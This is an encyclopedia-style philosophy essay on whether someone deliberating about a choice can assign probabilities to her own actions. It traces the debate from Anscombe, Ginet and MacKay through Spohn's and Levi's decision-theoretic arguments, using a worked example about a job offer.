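# Predicting one's own choices, and the claim that deliberation crowds out prediction

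## Choosing an act and predicting it

"Deliberation crowds out prediction" is the philosopher Isaac Levi's slogan for the claim that someone who is still deciding what to do cannot, or at least should not, assign a probability to what she will do. Philosophers and decision theorists have argued about versions of this claim since the 1950s.

Ruth has been offered a job in another city. She must answer by the end of next week and has not decided. Her friend Daniel has listened to her complain about her present work for most of a year, and he remembers that she accepted her last two job offers. He puts the odds that she will accept this one at 70%, and nobody finds that strange. Suppose Daniel tells Ruth this figure and all his evidence for it, and she thinks he has judged the evidence well. Can she also put the odds at 70% while she is still deciding?

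She has all of Daniel's evidence and is plainly unsure how things will turn out, which is a reason to answer yes. But the figure is an odd thing for her to consult, because whether she accepts is up to her, and she needs to look at the job to decide. The essay *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) addresses the general question of whether a person can treat an action as a live option and, at the same time, assign a probability to doing it.

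Wlodek Rabinowicz pointed out in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) that Kant had discussed a related puzzle. Kant held that we can view an action either as an event in nature, with causes like any other, or from the standpoint of freedom. He thought that even if we could predict a man's conduct as surely as an eclipse, we could still call him free. The modern dispute is narrower than Kant's contrast, which applies to anyone's actions at any time, because it concerns only how a person deliberating about her own present choice differs from those who are merely watching her.

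### Options, credences and bets

In this debate, an option is an act that the agent takes to be open to her and under her control in the choice she now faces. Ruth has two options, accepting and declining. Being happy in the new city is not an option, since she cannot bring it about just by choosing it. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, adds that the agent must fully believe that she will carry out the act if she chooses it. Deliberation is working out what to do by weighing the reasons for and against one's options.

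A credence is a degree of belief, which decision theorists express as a probability between 0 and 1. Daniel's credence that Ruth will accept is 0.7. If Ruth adopted that figure, she would have an act-credence, which is an unconditional credence that she will take a particular option now open to her. Having a credence is not quite the same as making a forecast. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek gave the example of a lottery with a million tickets. He has a credence of one in a million that any given ticket will win, but he doesn't forecast that any particular ticket will win. So "prediction" in Levi's slogan is a little misleading. If the stronger form of the claim were true, Ruth couldn't have even a noncommittal credence of 0.5.

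Decision theory uses credences to calculate an act's expected utility, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 60% chance that the new job would suit her, which she values at 100, and a 40% chance that it would go badly, which she values at 20. If she stays where she is, she has a 50% chance of a promotion, and she values staying at 80 with it and 50 without it.

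Accept: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68

Decline: 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65

Accepting has a slightly higher expected utility than declining. If rational choice means choosing the act with the highest expected utility, then accepting is her only admissible option, meaning the only one that the principles of rational choice permit. Declining is still available, though she would be choosing badly by her own standards. The two sums used four probabilities, none of which was the probability that she will accept.

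One traditional way to find out a person's credences is to look at the bets she would take. In Rabinowicz's example, a bet costs 90 and pays 200 if some event happens. The bet is fair for her if she would as readily buy it at that price as sell it. Her betting rate for the event is then the price divided by the stake, 90/200, or 0.45, and on the traditional view that is also her credence. With that credence, a 0.45 chance of gaining 110 exactly balances a 0.55 chance of losing 90.

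The method requires some idealisation even in easy cases. The sums must be small enough that twice the money is worth about twice as much to the bettor, and she must have a single price at which she is equally willing to buy or sell a bet. She must also not suspect that the bookmaker knows something she doesn't, since his offer to sell her a bet that pays out on rain might then be a reason to expect a dry day. These conditions cause little trouble with Daniel, who would buy or sell, for 70, a bet that pays 100 if Ruth accepts the job. The method is harder to apply to Ruth, because she can buy the same bet and then make it pay by taking the job. Levi and the German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn based arguments on this peculiarity.

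### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

Levi's slogan covers two claims, one much stronger than the other, which are usually cited in Rabinowicz's wording. The weak thesis is that an agent "does not assign extreme probabilities, one or zero," to the options she is choosing among. The strong thesis is that she "does not assign any probabilities at all" to them.

The strong thesis entails the weak one. If only the weak thesis is true, Ruth may agree with Daniel's 70%, or even with 99%, but she may not regard the matter as closed and go on deliberating about it. The strong thesis rules out even the 70%. Some versions of the weak thesis use certainty or knowledge instead of probabilities of one and zero, and Levi later amended Rabinowicz's wording to deal with some trivial exceptions.

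"Does not" can also mean several things. It might mean that people are incapable of having such credences, which is hard to believe, since Ruth could presumably give a number if Daniel pressed her. Levi claims that an agent could assign the probabilities but should not. Hájek, who rejects the thesis, also takes it as a claim about what is rational. Rabinowicz mentions a more modest reading, on which Ruth can predict her choice when she considers herself as an observer would, but not as the person deciding. She may switch between the two standpoints as often as she likes, but she can't occupy both at once. On that reading, she could answer Daniel's question, but she would have to interrupt her deliberation to do so.

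Neither thesis applies to other people's acts, so Daniel may keep his 70%, and Ruth may have any credence about whether Daniel will change jobs. On most versions, neither applies to her own later choices. Liu and Price (2019) note in *Heart of DARCness* that defenders let a deliberating agent have credences about what she will do at other times. Ruth can think it 80% likely that she will buy a car next year while she is still making up her mind about the job. In 1978, however, Spohn seems to have considered extending the strong thesis to future choices, though he had dropped the idea by 1999. Frederic Schick, another decision theorist, applies the weak thesis to choices that an agent expects to face later, on the ground that she can already agonise over them.

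The strong thesis also concerns only unconditional probabilities. Ruth's 60% for the job suiting her is conditional on her accepting it, and she can have it without any view on whether she will accept. If she says "if I take the job, it will probably suit me", she is predicting the result of accepting without saying how likely she is to accept. This matters because the calculation of expected utility above needs conditional probabilities.

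But the strong thesis does reach beyond the options themselves. Suppose Ruth thinks it 90% likely that her flat will be up for rent by the spring if she accepts, and 10% likely if she declines. Suppose she also has an overall credence of 66% that it will be up for rent. Then a little algebra gives her an act-credence whether she wanted one or not:

(0.66 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.70

Anyone who says Ruth can't assign the 70% must therefore say that she can't assign the 66% either, or a probability to any other event whose probability she thinks depends on her choice. Rabinowicz cites Spohn and Levi as accepting this. It makes the strong thesis a larger claim than it first appears, since most of what Ruth wonders about that week probably depends to some degree on whether she moves.

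### Three ways to say "I will be there on Friday"

Ruth's prospective employer has invited her to meet the team, and she says, "I will be there on Friday." Her words alone do not settle whether she is forecasting her own conduct or expressing an intention. In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) uses "prediction" broadly, to cover orders and expressions of intention as well as what she calls estimates of the future, which are what most people mean by predictions. She distinguishes estimates from expressions of intention by the justification, if any, that the speaker would give. Her example, as Speaks (2004) explains it in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, is "I am going to fail this exam". Asked why, one student might answer that he has failed every other exam in the course, which is evidence that he will fail. Another might answer that he wants to annoy his parents,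 which is a reason for failing but not evidence that he will.

If we read Ruth's sentence as a prediction, it rests on evidence about her. She might tell Daniel, for example, that she has never managed to turn down an invitation. The prediction is false if she isn't there on Friday, and even if she is, Daniel can fault it if her evidence was poor. If she had said there was a 70% chance she would be there, her absence alone wouldn't have proved her wrong, and Daniel would need many such forecasts to judge how good she is at making them.

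If Ruth is expressing an intention when she says she is going on Friday, her statement rests on her reasons for going. She wants to see the office before she gives her answer, and she can say she is going without considering how often she has turned up to things in the past. In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler distinguish this from prediction by the purpose of the reasoning. Someone who asks whether a politician will enter a race treats the answer as already fixed and tries to reach a conclusion that matches it. When Ruth asks herself whether she is going on Friday, her reasoning is supposed to settle the answer.

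Predictions and expressions of intention also fail in different ways. Anscombe compares a man's shopping list with a list that a detective makes while following him round the shop. If the detective's list does not match what is in the basket, the detective has made a mistake in his list, but if the shopper's list does not match, the shopper has bought the wrong things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) quotes Anscombe's description of the shopper's mistake as "not one of judgment but of performance". She makes an exception for mistaken beliefs about the means. If Ruth misreads the address and waits in the wrong building, she has made an error of judgment. An expression of intention can also be false from the start, if Ruth is lying about meaning to go. But if she means it on Monday and drops the plan on Wednesday for a good reason, nothing seems to have gone wrong.

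Intending an act may involve predicting it. Paul Grice noticed that it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not", and many philosophers explain the oddity by holding that to intend an act is, in part, to believe that one will do it. Others point to the forgetful man who intends to post his bills on the way to work but, knowing himself, does not believe that he will. So it is an open question whether every intention includes a prediction. Even philosophers who think it does can accept Donald Davidson's point that the reasons for intending to do something are generally quite different from the reasons for believing that one will do it.

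Suppose, finally, that Ruth says the sentence to the manager who is arranging the visit, and he clears the team's afternoon because of it. Now it is most naturally a commitment, which gives him a claim on her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains that a promise creates an obligation to the person who receives it, not to people in general. H. L. A. Hart thought that this person gains temporary authority over the other's will in that one matter. David Owens also argues that people often want such authority for its own sake, apart from any interest in knowing what will happen. If Ruth stays away, she has wronged the manager, even if she was sincere on Monday and the evidence that she would come was good. Changing her mind does not end the obligation. The manager can release her from it, though, which nobody can do for a failed prediction.

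Under American contract law, a statement of intention can count as a commitment regardless of what the speaker privately thinks. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a standard summary of that law reprinted by Open Casebook, defines a promise as a manifestation of intention "so made as to justify a promisee in understanding that a commitment" exists. By that test, Ruth could bind herself while believing that she had only mentioned her plans.

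Governments and AI companies also make announcements about things they will themselves decide, such as next year's tax rate or which tests to run before releasing a model. If outsiders cannot tell whether an announcement is a forecast, an intention or a commitment, they will not know whether a later change of course reflects a bad estimate, an ordinary change of mind or a breach. If the strong thesis holds for organisations as well as for people, an organisation that is still deciding what to do has no probability of its own for that choice, and so has none to publish.

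## 1957 to 1970: whether you can know a decision before you make it

The early debate was about knowledge and hardly involved probabilities. Can Ruth know on Monday that on Friday she will decide to take the job? Philosophers who said no built on Anscombe's 1957 distinction between predictions, which rest on evidence, and expressions of intention, which rest on reasons for acting.

Chevarie-Cossette (2020), in *Sceptical Deliberations*, separates the questions Ruth might ask herself by whether they end in a belief or a decision. "Will I?" and "Should I?" end in a belief, and "Shall I?" ends in a decision. Ruth could therefore conclude that she should take the job and still not have decided to take it.

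In *Decision, Intention and Certainty* (1958), Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart argued that people can be certain of their own future acts without relying on evidence. While Ruth is making up her mind, she is uncertain what she will do. Her reasons for taking the job end that uncertainty, since she has learned nothing new about her habits. Hampshire and Hart also thought that someone who is certain of his own future act purely from past experience is treating it as partly out of his control. For example, a man who says he will lose his temper at the meeting because he always does is not announcing a decision.

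Oldenquist's *Self-Prediction* (1967) states the resulting dilemma. A person who knows what he will try to do tomorrow has nothing left to decide, because either he has already decided or he believes that the matter is not up to him.

### Ginet's argument

The American philosopher Carl Ginet used this idea to attack determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. His article *Can the Will Be Caused?* (1962) is short, and its argument goes roughly like this:

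1. To decide is to pass from uncertainty about what one will do into a kind of knowledge of it.
2. Someone who already knew what she was going to decide would have no such uncertainty, and so would have nothing to decide.
3. So it is impossible for a person to know what her decision will be before she makes it.
4. If a decision could have a cause, it would be possible for the person to know beforehand what her decision will be.
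5. So a decision cannot have a cause.

The impossibility Ginet claims in step 3 is conceptual, so it doesn't depend on how complicated brains are or how much psychologists know. Step 4 is about possibility in principle. If Ruth's decision has causes, they lie in the past, and it seems logically possible for her to learn about them, learn the relevant laws, and work out the result.

Oldenquist points out that if Ruth can accept the job only by deciding to, then whatever is enough to make her accept must include her decision. If the decision has no cause, nothing that happened before it was enough to make her accept. Her decision would then be an uncaused part of what causes her to accept, which is roughly what many believers in free will want.

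### Does deciding require ignorance?

It's hard to say what Ruth comes to know by deciding, which is a problem for step 1. Oldenquist notes that a person who has decided may still falter, change his mind or die before tomorrow. So Ruth's decision doesn't let her know that she will take the job. At most she now knows that she has decided to, and Ginet would need another account of what she didn't know beforehand.

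Still, step 3 is intuitively very appealing, and Oldenquist lists ways to explain away people's claims to know their own future decisions. Such a person may have already decided and be thinking of when he will announce it. He may have decided tentatively and be assuming that his last-minute review will change nothing. He may be counting a later reaffirmation as a new decision, or mistaking a likelihood for knowledge.

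Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, gives a harder case. At 10 a.m. Mr. Hawkins decides to take his son bowling at 3 p.m. and asks his secretary to remind him at 2:45. At 2:44, preoccupied with the day's business, he starts wondering whether to play golf at three or take his son bowling. A minute later the secretary reminds him and he readily agrees. He seems to have believed all along that he would go bowling, as people believe many things they aren't thinking about, yet he was deliberating about it.

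One could reply that Ginet's claim is restricted to what a person has in mind at the time. Kapitan instead allows that Hawkins may already believe he will go bowling, as long as he takes himself not to have a belief about it yet. Kapitan thinks this keeps the core of Ginet's insight, and I see no reason to dispute that, but it turns a claim about what deciders know into a claim about how their situation looks to them. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, rejects even the restricted claim, since she holds that one can be certain of a decision and still make it.

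### From "she cannot know" to "it has no cause"

Even if steps 1 to 3 are right, step 4 is doubtful, as a parallel case shows. On Thursday Ruth will learn for the first time what salary the new employer is offering. She can't know it on Monday, because then she wouldn't be learning it for the first time on Thursday. This is as much a conceptual impossibility as Ginet's. But her learning it on Thursday has an ordinary cause, the arrival of a letter, and the person who wrote the letter knows on Monday exactly what she will learn.

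The same goes for decisions. Even if Ruth can't know beforehand what she will decide, Daniel might. According to Oldenquist, A. J. Stenner objected in 1964 that an event can be predictable in principle without being predictable in every circumstance, and the exceptions may include cases where the predictor is the person deciding.

Ginet could answer that Ruth is as able as Daniel to learn about past events and laws. But if step 3 is true, Ruth decides only if she doesn't already know the outcome. Any causes sufficient for her decision must therefore also ensure that she doesn't know it beforehand, so they could never all be in place if she had already worked out the result. This makes step 3, which Ginet needs, a reason to reject step 4.

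Some philosophers have drawn a more modest conclusion, that a person who is deliberating must at least believe that nothing has yet determined her choice. Kapitan attributes versions of this to Ginet, Richard Taylor and Peter van Inwagen. If they are right, anyone who believes in determinism contradicts herself whenever she deliberates. Kapitan replies that they have confused lacking a belief with believing the opposite. A person who is deliberating does not believe that something has already settled her choice, but it doesn't follow that she believes nothing has.

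Kapitan's example is Nadia, who is choosing among 32 flavours of ice cream. An astrologer has convinced her that the stars already rule out her choosing one of them, but she has no idea which. On the view Kapitan opposes, she can't rationally deliberate and has to go without ice cream. That seems absurd, because she is hungry, has likes and dislikes, and will get a good flavour only by thinking about it. As far as she can tell, each flavour is still open to her, and that seems to be all the openness she needs to deliberate.

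### Pears, Goldman and the book of life

Rabinowicz counts David Pears, in *Predicting and Deciding* (1968), and Alvin Goldman, in the sixth chapter of *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), among the supporters of some version of the weak thesis. Goldman accepted that a person can't know, while deliberating, which act he will do. But he also thought that determinism might well be true, so he had to reject the inference that an act has no cause because the agent can't yet know what it will be.

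Goldman's best-known contribution is a story he first told in *Actions, predictions, and books of life* (1968). Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* (2012) reprints the passage. Goldman imagines finding an old library book with his own name as its title. It describes his childhood correctly, and its entry for 3:03 correctly describes him as reading the book at that moment. To prove the book wrong, he looks up an entry for eighteen minutes later, which reads "He is reading this sentence," and resolves not to read that sentence at that time.

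He closes the book to be safe. He drifts into a memory, reopens the book at an earlier part to enjoy it, and loses track of time. Suddenly he remembers his plan. It's now 3:21, and he thinks the entry was for 3:19, so he believes he has won. He looks for the entry to make sure, and his eye falls on "He is reading this sentence," which is the entry for 3:21.

Goldman cautiously concluded that our world may be deterministic, since the imagined world is deterministic and contains written predictions of what people do, yet looks very much like ours. The story works well against the view that anyone who reads a correct forecast of their own actions must feel forced to carry it out. Its reader does what he wants all afternoon and makes an ordinary mistake about the time, without anything forcing him.

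The story doesn't refute step 3, though, because the reader never accepts the forecast and then decides to do what it describes. He sets out to falsify it, and fails only because he misremembers the hour. A more careful reader could succeed. In Broadview Press' *Free Will* (2011), the perverse Fred Schmidlap reads his book in advance and puts on different socks from the ones it predicts. No book that Fred reads can be right about his socks, however good the scientist who wrote it. So Goldman's book is possible only for readers who, for whatever reason, end up doing what they have read. But Fred's perversity might itself have causes, and a scientist who didn't show him the prediction could still predict his socks.

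### MacKay: what happens when the chooser hears the forecast

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, centred his argument on what happens when someone tells the chooser the prediction. He presented it in a BBC talk in 1957 and again in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). He was willing to suppose that the brain is as mechanical as a clock. A scientist with a complete description of Ruth's brain at noon might then calculate that she will accept the job at six. If he locks the calculation in a drawer and she accepts at six, his prediction was right.

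Now suppose the scientist shows Ruth the forecast at one o'clock. MacKay assumed that any change in what she believes involves a change in her brain. If she comes to believe the forecast, her brain is no longer in the state from which the scientist calculated it, and the forecast may be wrong. He could look instead for a forecast that will come true if she believes it, and he might find one. But he has then calculated only what she will do if she believes it. If she doesn't, her brain is in a different state, so she need not be making a mistake. Ruth may therefore not be bound to believe a forecast once she has seen it, even if it was correct while it was in the drawer and Daniel would have been mistaken to disbelieve it.

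The word "may" matters because Ruth might accept the job whatever the scientist told her. In that case, his forecast is right whether or not she believes it, and she would be wrong to doubt it. MacKay's argument is strongest when the decision is close enough that hearing the forecast could change it.

Oldenquist sets out a related argument in which the chooser predicts her own choice. Suppose Ruth concludes from everything she knows about the past that she will accept. Before she can rely on this conclusion, she has to rule out that reaching it will make her decline, perhaps because she dislikes being so predictable. But ruling this out is another fact about her that might affect her choice, so she has to rule out that effect too. She can never finish, because her latest thought is never among the data she calculated from.

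As Oldenquist points out, none of this is special to people. He describes a machine that reads predictions from punched cards and is built to do x when the card predicts y, and y when the card predicts x. Nobody can feed it a correct prediction, but nobody would say it has free will. *Libertarian free will and quantum indeterminism* (2012) makes what seems the right objection to libertarians who might hope for more from MacKay, which is that being unpredictable is not the same as being free.

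Later writers have connected MacKay's idea with the theory of computation. Seth Lloyd's *A Turing test for free will* (2013) proves that even a completely deterministic decider can't in general work out its decision beforehand, and presents this as a precise form of MacKay's suggestion. According to *Uncomputability and free will* (2012), MacKay himself denied that his argument had any connection with Gödel's or Turing's theorems. None of this rules out other people predicting Ruth's choice. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Scott Aaronson observes that a forecaster can seal a prediction in an envelope for the chooser to open after choosing.

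MacKay and Ginet both hold that the chooser is badly placed to foresee her own choice, but for different reasons. Ginet's reason is the meaning of the word "decide", so it would apply even if Ruth had her knowledge from an infallible oracle and the knowledge had no effect on which option she took. MacKay's reason is that information changes the person who receives it. Information can change a stock market in the same way, though no one person is deciding there. MacKay also allowed that Ruth's choice might have a complete set of causes, which Ginet denied. If the regress that Oldenquist describes is sound, it counts against Ginet, because Ruth's decision could have causes even though she couldn't work it out from them, and step 4 would then be false.

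### Certainty and likelihood

Roughly steps 2 and 3 of Ginet's argument survive, and even these look better as claims about certainty than about knowledge. In *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, Baker considers a writer who knows from experience that he won't finish a paper without a firm deadline. Most philosophers think that people can know things without being completely certain of them. If so, the writer still has a reason to think about whether to finish, because this time he might do it even without one. Baker concludes that certainty, rather than knowledge, rules out rational deliberation, and only when it comes from a source other than the person's own deliberation, such as a brain scan or an oracle. If Ruth is certain because she has just made up her mind, her certainty results from her decision and doesn't prevent it.

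Neither Ginet's argument nor the regress rules out assigning probabilities to one's own choices. Oldenquist limits the regress to predictions that a person knows are based on all the relevant causes, and sets aside those that yield "only a likelihood". Ginet's argument applies only to a person who has no uncertainty left, so it supports the weak thesis at most, and Ruth may still agree with Daniel's 70%.

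## 1977 to 1997: Spohn and Levi on why an agent's options have no probabilities

Spohn and Levi argued that Ruth should not even agree with Daniel that she is 70% likely to accept the job. Their argument came from a technical question in decision theory about which items should have a probability when a theorist writes down everything a person believes about a choice she faces.

### Savage's framework and Jeffrey's

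In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage published what became the standard theory of decision. It describes a decision using states, which are the ways the world might be, consequences, which are what the person might end up with, and acts, which pair each state with a consequence. If a person is deciding whether to take an umbrella, the states are rain and no rain. Taking it pairs rain with staying dry, and no rain with carrying an umbrella needlessly. She has probabilities for the states and utilities for the consequences, and these give each act an expected utility. The theory does not include a probability that she will take the umbrella. Chai and colleagues (2016) count this "clean separation" between chance in nature and the decision maker's will as an advantage of Savage's theory.

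The theory works only with states that the person's acts don't affect, and these can be hard to find. Savage wondered whether it was good, or even possible, to insist that "acts are without influence on events and events without influence on well-being". In 1964 Peter Fishburn proposed dropping the states and giving the person a separate set of probabilities for the consequences of each act. Ruth's sums about the job used probabilities of this kind. Fishburn didn't give the acts themselves probabilities either.

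Richard Jeffrey did, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). He disliked keeping beliefs and desires in separate compartments, since a person can both expect rain tomorrow and hope for it. So he put everything, including acts, into a single stock of propositions, and gave each of them a probability and a utility. (He made an exception for contradictions, which have no utility.) A proposition's utility is the average over the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Ruth values accepting at 68 and declining at 65, so if her act-credence for accepting is 0.7, the proposition that she will either accept or decline has this utility:

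0.7 × 68 + 0.3 × 65 = 67.1

Jeffrey also seems to need act-credences for a more basic reason. The value of accepting depends on how likely the job is to suit Ruth if she accepts, and he treated that likelihood as a conditional probability. Probability theory defines the probability of S conditional on A as P(S & A) divided by P(A), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. If Ruth has no P(A), this ratio is undefined.

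### Spohn's principle

In *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, Spohn (1977) turned Savage's practice into a rule. He wrote that an adequate model of a decision "must not explicitly or implicitly contain any subjective probabilities for acts". He allowed only trivial exceptions, such as the probability of an act given that one does it. He thought that nearly all decision theorists already followed the rule and that they found it too obvious to mention.

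He used "act" to mean whatever the model treats as completely under the person's control. Walking across town is an act if the model leaves out everything that might stop the person on the way. If the model represents the walk step by step, it has to include possible hindrances, and then the person can assign a probability to getting there.

People do seem to put odds on their own acts, though. Spohn considered the remark that he was very unlikely to wear his shorts outdoors next winter. He thought the remark really meant that he was unlikely to be in a situation where shorts would be the best choice, for example because the temperature was above 20 degrees or someone had offered him 1,000 marks to wear them. Once he has to decide whether to put them on, the remark is out of place.

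Spohn's *Grundlagen der Entscheidungstheorie* (1978) has two more examples. In the first, someone playing chess by post tells a visitor that he will probably castle on the queen's side. If the visitor keeps asking whether he really believes this, the player will eventually snap that the question is whether he wants to. In the second, a man says "yes" when a friend asks if he is coming to the party tonight. He is announcing that he will come, or perhaps promising to, but he isn't predicting it. Spohn claimed only that these examples show that many remarks about one's own future acts are not predictions. A person could make such a remark and also have an act-credence. Spohn relied on two arguments for the principle itself.

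### Betting on one's own act

One argument starts from the traditional view that a credence is a betting rate. Someone's betting rate for rain is the same whether the bet is large or small.

Spohn argued that bets on one's own acts don't work like this. In *Grundlagen der Entscheidungstheorie* he imagined someone offering him money to see a certain film. He would probably go for 30 marks, but he wouldn't for 3. The amount he had to pay if he stayed at home would make no difference to him, presumably because he need never pay it. He said that calling this a bet was almost a misuse of language.

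Rabinowicz illustrated the argument with a numerical example. Suppose Ruth can do A or B, and prefers B by 4 units. Someone offers her a bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15. If she buys the bet and does A, she gains 5, which more than makes up for the 4 she loses by not doing B, so the bet is worth taking. If the bet costs 4 and pays 6, she gains only 2, so it isn't worth taking. Yet the price is two-thirds of the payout in both cases. If Ruth had a betting rate for A above two-thirds, she would want both bets, and if she had a lower one, she would want neither.

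Two further bets make the point more sharply:

| Price | Payout | Price ÷ payout | Net gain if she does A | Worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 0.67 | 5 | Yes |
| 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 2 | No |
| 95 | 100 | 0.95 | 5 | Yes |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 3 | No |

She should take a bet at terrible odds and turn down one at excellent odds, because only the net gain matters. So she has no betting rate for A, and if credences are betting rates, she has no credence that she will do A either.

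The argument assumes that Ruth is sure she will do A once she has bought the bet. Rabinowicz later disputed this assumption. But Spohn seems right that offering someone a bet on her own act is much like offering to pay her for it. Her answer shows how much money it would take to get her to act. Whether she also lacks a degree of belief about doing A depends on how closely belief is tied to betting.

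### Probabilities with no work to do

Spohn's other argument is simpler and doesn't involve money. A person deciding what to do considers what each act might lead to and how much she would like the results. She then chooses the act she likes most, "be its probability as it may", as Spohn put it. If Ruth's calculation also included a 10% or 90% probability that she will accept, the expected utility of each act would stay the same, and so would the act with the highest.

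Spohn thought this mattered because theorists cannot observe a person's credences directly. They infer what she believes and wants from her choices and preferences. If her act-credence could take any value without affecting her choices or preferences, theorists could not find out what it was and would have no reason to include it in their model.

This argument concerns what belongs in a model of choice and leaves open whether people have act-credences for other purposes. *Grundlagen der Entscheidungstheorie* concludes only that such probabilities, if they exist, are not decision theory's immediate concern. Ruth might still need one to tell her landlord how likely she is to move out. Critics also argue that act-credences can affect a choice, citing cases such as Death in Damascus, in which the act a person expects to do starts to look like the wrong one. Still, Rabinowicz reports that Spohn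 thought the argument about models of choice, more than the one about bets, made the strong thesis so appealing.

Levi agreed with Spohn that act-credences play no useful part in deliberation, and called them "a useless epiphenomenon". Levi also claimed that all inquiry is practical, which Spohn did not, and this gave him a more general reason to distrust credences that play no part in choice. On his view, even a scientist revising a theory is choosing among the available changes of mind in light of her goals. So the role of probabilities in science, as in everyday decisions, is to help calculate expected values.

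### Events that depend on the act

The earlier sum about Ruth's flat, which turned her overall 66% into an act-credence of 70%, used a formula that Spohn gave in 1977. Let E be an event that Ruth thinks more likely if she does A than if she doesn't. The ordinary rules of probability give:

P(E) = P(A) × P(E|A) + [1 − P(A)] × P(E|not-A)

Here P(E|A) is the probability of E given that she does A. Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms that contain P(A) gives:

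P(E) − P(E|not-A) = P(A) × [P(E|A) − P(E|not-A)]

Dividing by the last bracket then gives her act-credence:

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E|not-A)] / [P(E|A) − P(E|not-A)]

Suppose Ruth thinks her present employer is 70% likely to advertise a vacancy this month if she accepts the new job, and 10% likely if she declines. She also thinks that, all in all, there is a 34% chance of an advertisement. Then her credence that she will accept is:

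(0.34 − 0.1) / (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.4

Without the 0.4, she can say how likely the advertisement is if she accepts and how likely it is if she declines, but she can't combine the two into an overall probability.

Her credence that it will rain on Friday implies nothing about what she will do, because the rain doesn't depend on her answer. The two conditional probabilities are then equal, and the formula would require dividing by zero. Spohn observed that a theorist who gives someone an unconditional probability for an event is therefore assuming that she thinks her acts make no difference to it. Savage gave his states unconditional probabilities, so on Spohn's principle he had little choice but to keep them independent of acts.

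Duncan Luce and David Krantz had tried to relax that requirement in 1971. In their theory, an act can rule out some states, as flying somewhere rules out having a car crash on the way. But they still gave every set of states an unconditional probability. Spohn objected that the states compatible with an act are those in which the person does it, and that Luce and Krantz had therefore assigned credences to acts without noticing.

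### Levi's argument

Levi set out his own argument in essays from 1989 and 1991, which he reprinted in *The Covenant of Reason* (1997). He credited Spohn and another philosopher, Teddy Seidenfeld, with pushing him towards the strong thesis. Like Spohn, he imagined a bet on one's own act, but he treated buying the bet and doing the act as parts of a single choice.

Suppose A has an expected utility of 10 and B has one of 6. Someone offers Ruth a bet that pays 5 if she does A, at a price p. She now has four options, with these expected utilities:

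| | Do A | Do B |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the bet | 15 − p | 6 − p |
| Refuse the bet | 10 | 6 |

She can get 10 by refusing the bet and doing A, so she has no reason to do B, whatever the price p of the bet. Buying the bet and doing A is better than refusing it and doing A if p is less than 5, equally good if p is 5, and worse if p is more than 5. So she would pay up to 5 for a bet that pays 5, which makes her betting rate for A 5/5, or 1. If her betting rate is also her credence, she is certain that she will do A and won't do B.

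Levi then applied the weak thesis. If Ruth is certain she won't do B, then B is no longer one of her options, and she can only choose A. The same reasoning works when more than one act is best. If a third act, C, is also worth 10, she will pay up to 5 for a bet that pays 5 if she does either A or C, so she is certain that she will do one of them, and B is again not an option. In every decision, the available options are exactly the admissible ones.

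Levi thought this would defeat the purpose of the theory of rational choice. People use its principles to police their own conduct, which makes sense only if the principles sometimes rule out something the person could otherwise have done. If every inadmissible act is already unavailable, the principles never do this. Levi avoided this result by denying that Ruth should have credences for A and B while she is choosing between them.

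One could also avoid Levi's conclusion by denying that credences are betting rates, by holding that an act can remain an option even for someone who is certain she won't do it, or by accepting that the principles of rational choice never forbid an available option. Levi admits that the last position is consistent, since a person may regard herself as having only one option. He also says he always meant the argument to depend on equating credences with betting rates, so it doesn't show that act-credences are contradictory. An agent may have them as long as she doesn't use them to calculate expected values, though Levi thinks they would then be pointless.

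Levi's inference that Ruth must be absolutely certain about A is questionable. The weak thesis, as he understands it, concerns absolute certainty, which he distinguishes from a probability of 1. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads will settle at one half with probability 1, but it is not absolutely certain to do so. Levi infers Ruth's certainty from the fact that she would pay the full 5, not infinitesimally less. But by ordinary arithmetic, a bet that the proportion of heads will settle at one half is also worth its full payout. His inference therefore needs a finer scale, on which that bet is worth infinitesimally less.

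Levi's example can also be run with bets on B, the worse act. If such a bet pays 5, Ruth would pay at most 1 for it, because she loses 4 units by not doing A. If it pays 20, she would pay up to 16. The ratio of price to payout changes from 0.2 to 0.8, so B has no betting rate, as Spohn said. Levi got his figure of 0 for B by subtracting A's rate from 1. A degree of belief shouldn't depend on which act one asks about first, which gives some support to Rabinowicz's later conclusion that bets are the wrong way to measure it here.

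### Jeffrey's theory and Newcomb's problem

If the strong thesis is right, Jeffrey's original theory can't be a theory of deliberation, because it gives a probability to everything, including the options. Levi and Spohn agreed about this. *Grundlagen der Entscheidungstheorie* also criticises how Jeffrey averages utilities. A diner who prefers ice cream to fruit doesn't care whether the menu offers "ice cream" or "ice cream or fruit", because he will order ice cream either way. In Jeffrey's theory the longer menu is generally worth less to him, since fruit brings down the average. Spohn remarks that this would be correct if the restaurant chose each diner's dessert by rolling dice.

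Jeffrey could answer that the diner is certain to order ice cream, so fruit has no weight in the average. But then, by the weak thesis, fruit isn't an option for the diner, which is Levi's problem again.

Spohn also objected to the act-credences themselves. Suppose doing A is worth 20 to someone, not doing it is worth −10, and her situation as a whole is worth 0. The value of the whole situation must be the probability-weighted average of the other two values, so 20 × P(A) − 10 × [1 − P(A)] = 0, and P(A) is 1/3. This means she thinks she is twice as likely to do the worse thing as the better one. Spohn thought this unacceptable, and it is if act-credences are supposed to reflect how good the acts are. But if they are ordinary beliefs based on evidence, a person who knows she has a weak will might well have such credences.

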